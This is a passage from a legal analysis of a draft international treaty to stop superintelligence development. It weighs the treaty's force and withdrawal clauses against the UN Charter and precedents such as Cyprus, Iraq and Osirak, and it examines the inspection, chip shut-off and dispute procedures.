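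Turkey's reliance on the clause is still controversial. Kareklas, in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, argues that the treaty gave Turkey no right to intervene militarily. *How Cyprus paid the price of vague wording*, a commentary in the Cyprus Mail, blames the text for not specifying whether "action" includes force. A legal opinion on the Turkish Foreign Ministry's website records a more basic objection, that a treaty right to use force unilaterally would be void for conflicting with a peremptory norm.

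MIRI's draft expressly lists military action, which makes consent easier to prove but makes the clause harder to reconcile with the UN Charter. A lawyer can read "action" in the Cyprus treaty as peaceful action, which is consistent with the Charter, but cannot read a clause about destroying hardware by military means that way. The draft's ban on permanent occupation may also achieve little, since Turkish troops have been in Cyprus for more than fifty years with no agreed date for leaving.

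Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, is a better model. It allows the Union to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state and government must first decide to intervene, by consensus or a two-thirds majority, so no member may act alone. The clause also applies to crimes that international law already defines, whereas Article XII addresses a future danger that experts dispute.

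The Union has never used Article 4(h). In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi and threatened to seek intervention under the clause if the government refused them. Burundi refused, and the following month the heads of state decided not to send the troops without its agreement. Some lawyers think the Union would also need the UN Security Council's permission, because Article 53 of the UN Charter requires it for enforcement action by regional organisations. Others reply that the member states have already consented.

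### States that never joined, and states that left

Consent cannot justify action against a state that never gave it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds an outside state only if that state accepts the obligation in writing. Article XII nevertheless covers any "non-Party" whose activities are "in violation of" the draft's articles, although a state that never joined cannot violate them.

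The members also cannot enlarge Article 51 by agreeing that superintelligence "anywhere on earth, would be a threat to all Parties". Their agreement would be evidence of what they believed, but Article 51 requires an armed attack. In the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members agree that an armed attack on one of them counts as an attack on all. This determines who may be expected to respond, but there must still be an armed attack. MIRI's draft would let the coalition respond to a training run alone.

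If nearly every state joined, the agreement would be much stronger evidence that governments now interpreted the Charter differently. A small coalition could not change the Charter for everyone else, even if it included the two leading AI powers.

A state outside the treaty would also not have promised to refrain from retaliation, so it would keep its right of self-defence if bombed. The Security Council could order sanctions against the attacker. Coalition members would have to impose them despite their promise to each other, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other agreement. The United States or China could veto sanctions against itself, so this rule would matter mainly when a less powerful member carried out the strike.

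The International Court of Justice applied Article 103 of the UN Charter in the Lockerbie case in 1992. Libya relied on an aviation-security convention to resist handing over two men suspected of bombing an airliner. The court refused to order interim protection for Libya because, on a first examination, a Security Council resolution demanding the men's surrender prevailed over the convention. Article 103 would similarly limit Article I of MIRI's draft, which obliges members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against outsiders, so Article I could not oblige a member to help with an unlawful strike.

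Article XV is meant to constrain states that withdraw. A member may withdraw on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but must give twelve months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a rival proposal, suggests four months. Before leaving, the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence suggests that it is working on superintelligence.

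The duty to give up the hardware is binding because it falls due while the state is still a member. It is much more doubtful that the treaty could still authorize force against the state after it leaves. The Vienna Convention releases a departing state from further performance unless the treaty provides otherwise, and the coalition could argue that Article XV does. But a state that has formally left and objects to an attack can hardly be said to consent to it.

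Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent Resolution 1718, in which the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty three years earlier. However, the Council was using its Charter powers, which bind every UN member, and it did not authorise force. Scher and colleagues admit that the duties they would impose on a state that withdraws from their treaty go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

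Article XII could invalidate the whole treaty. The Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, and does not allow them to remove the offending clause and keep the rest. If a court decided that Article XII permitted aggression against states outside the treaty, the limits on training and the chip inspections would be void too. Judges would probably try to avoid this by reading the clause as subject to the UN Charter, but the drafters could easily write that limit into the text.

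### The precedents the authors cite

The paper proposing the treaty explains that precedents show a plan is feasible, not that it will work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft was published, Scher (2025) argued from Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran that, in extreme situations, countries are sometimes willing to use force against dangerous technology abroad. That is true, but it does not show that they had a right to do so.

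The first example is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which is also the only one named in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Article XII. It is a poor precedent for a clause that lets one state act alone, because it gives the power to take military action to the Security Council. The Council also imposed the UN sanctions on Iran, which are another of the examples.

The closest precedent is Iraq in the 1990s. After the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and sent inspectors to check. Iraq obstructed them, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in Operation Desert Fox. MIRI proposes a similar sequence, with inspections first and force when they fail. But the United States and Britain relied mainly on earlier Council resolutions, arguing that Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force. Russia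 and China rejected that argument. The inspectors had left before the bombing and did not return for almost four years, so the operation also deprived the outside world of its best source of information.

Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran add little as precedents, since nobody has offered a legal defence of Stuxnet and the states that struck Iran did not rely on its nuclear programme alone. The list of precedents also omits the Security Council's condemnation of the Osirak raid. Any government that relied on the list in a legal argument would immediately have to answer that condemnation.

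### Why the authors are explicit

The authors concede that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. They make it explicit because they think the agreement works only if it deters, and a government that wrongly expects to benefit from superintelligence must know what other states may do. This also lets them set limits, such as the public statement and the ban on using the action as a pretext. They also argue that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its own security. MIRI says the aim is to avert military conflict by giving frightened governments alternatives, including inspections, a dispute procedure and an orderly way to leave.

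The argument for limits is good, since a government that bombs under rules is likely to do less damage than one without any. But the treaty could keep the limits without claiming a right to use force. A clause could require any member that used force to publish its reasons and submit to review, and state that nothing in the treaty permits force contrary to the UN Charter. The argument from deterrence is weaker in law, because threatening outsiders with an unlawful strike is itself unlawful.

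The coalition would also have a lawful route to the power it wants. The United States and China are permanent members of the Security Council. If Britain, France and Russia did not use their vetoes, the Council could limit training everywhere and authorise force against a state that ignored the limits. The Council has made rules for all states before, as in Resolution 1540 (2004), which required every state to act to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The draft mentions an appeal to the Council only as one of several steps before a strike, although it is the step that could make the strike legal.

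### What such a treaty could add to a plea

The rest of the draft would help State A more than Article XII would. If both states have joined and the company in State B is training a model far above the limit without permission, State B has breached the agreement by allowing the run. That breach is the prior wrong State A needs to justify countermeasures, perhaps including the shutdown command.

State A might not need a countermeasure. Article VII allows monitored chips to carry a remote shut-off that the Executive Council could use if it could not verify compliance. A member would have consented in advance to a specific act that harms nobody and may be reversible, which is much easier to defend than consent to an air strike. But the Council would control the shut-off, so State A could not use it alone. The paper also suggests that the United States and China could install kill switches in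 each other's clusters, though using them would shut the clusters down permanently.

An agreed danger threshold would also help State A prove a grave and imminent peril. State B could hardly dismiss concern about the run as a rival's opinion if it had already agreed that unsupervised training on that scale was too dangerous to allow. But exceeding 10²⁴ operations would be stronger evidence of a breach than of peril, since a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would exceed it too. Crossing a threshold based on abilities would be better evidence of peril. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests limits on systems that can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks without human help, and a system that crossed such a limit would already show part of the danger State A must prove.

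Inspectors could provide the evidence that State A lacks in the example. The Coalition Technical Body would receive code and data for permitted training runs above the lower threshold, and could examine a model during training and pause the run. For suspected secret work, the draft protects whistleblowers and requires the host state to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council. The inspectors' report would carry more weight than State A's intelligence, but it might also harm State A's case, as the IAEA's evidence harmed Israel's in 1981. Either the United States or China could block an inspection, so the system would be least effective against the two countries with the most advanced AI.

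The dispute procedure would create a record of what State A had tried before acting. Once State A raised a concern, State B would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If State A complained on day 60 and the Council agreed at once, inspectors could be inside the data centre by about day 66, with more than seven weeks of training left. If State B refused to answer or to admit them, State A would be much closer to showing that it had no alternative. If State A skipped the procedure, State B could argue that State A had ignored a lawful alternative.

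Membership would also limit State A's own contribution to the danger, because State A would have to stop its large training runs. A court could still ask what State A had done before it joined.

Much less of this would help against a state that had not joined the treaty. Inspectors would have no right to enter, and the state would not have accepted the danger line. State A could still offer membership and access to monitored chips in return for inspections. If the state refused, that would improve State A's record, though the refusal would not break any law.
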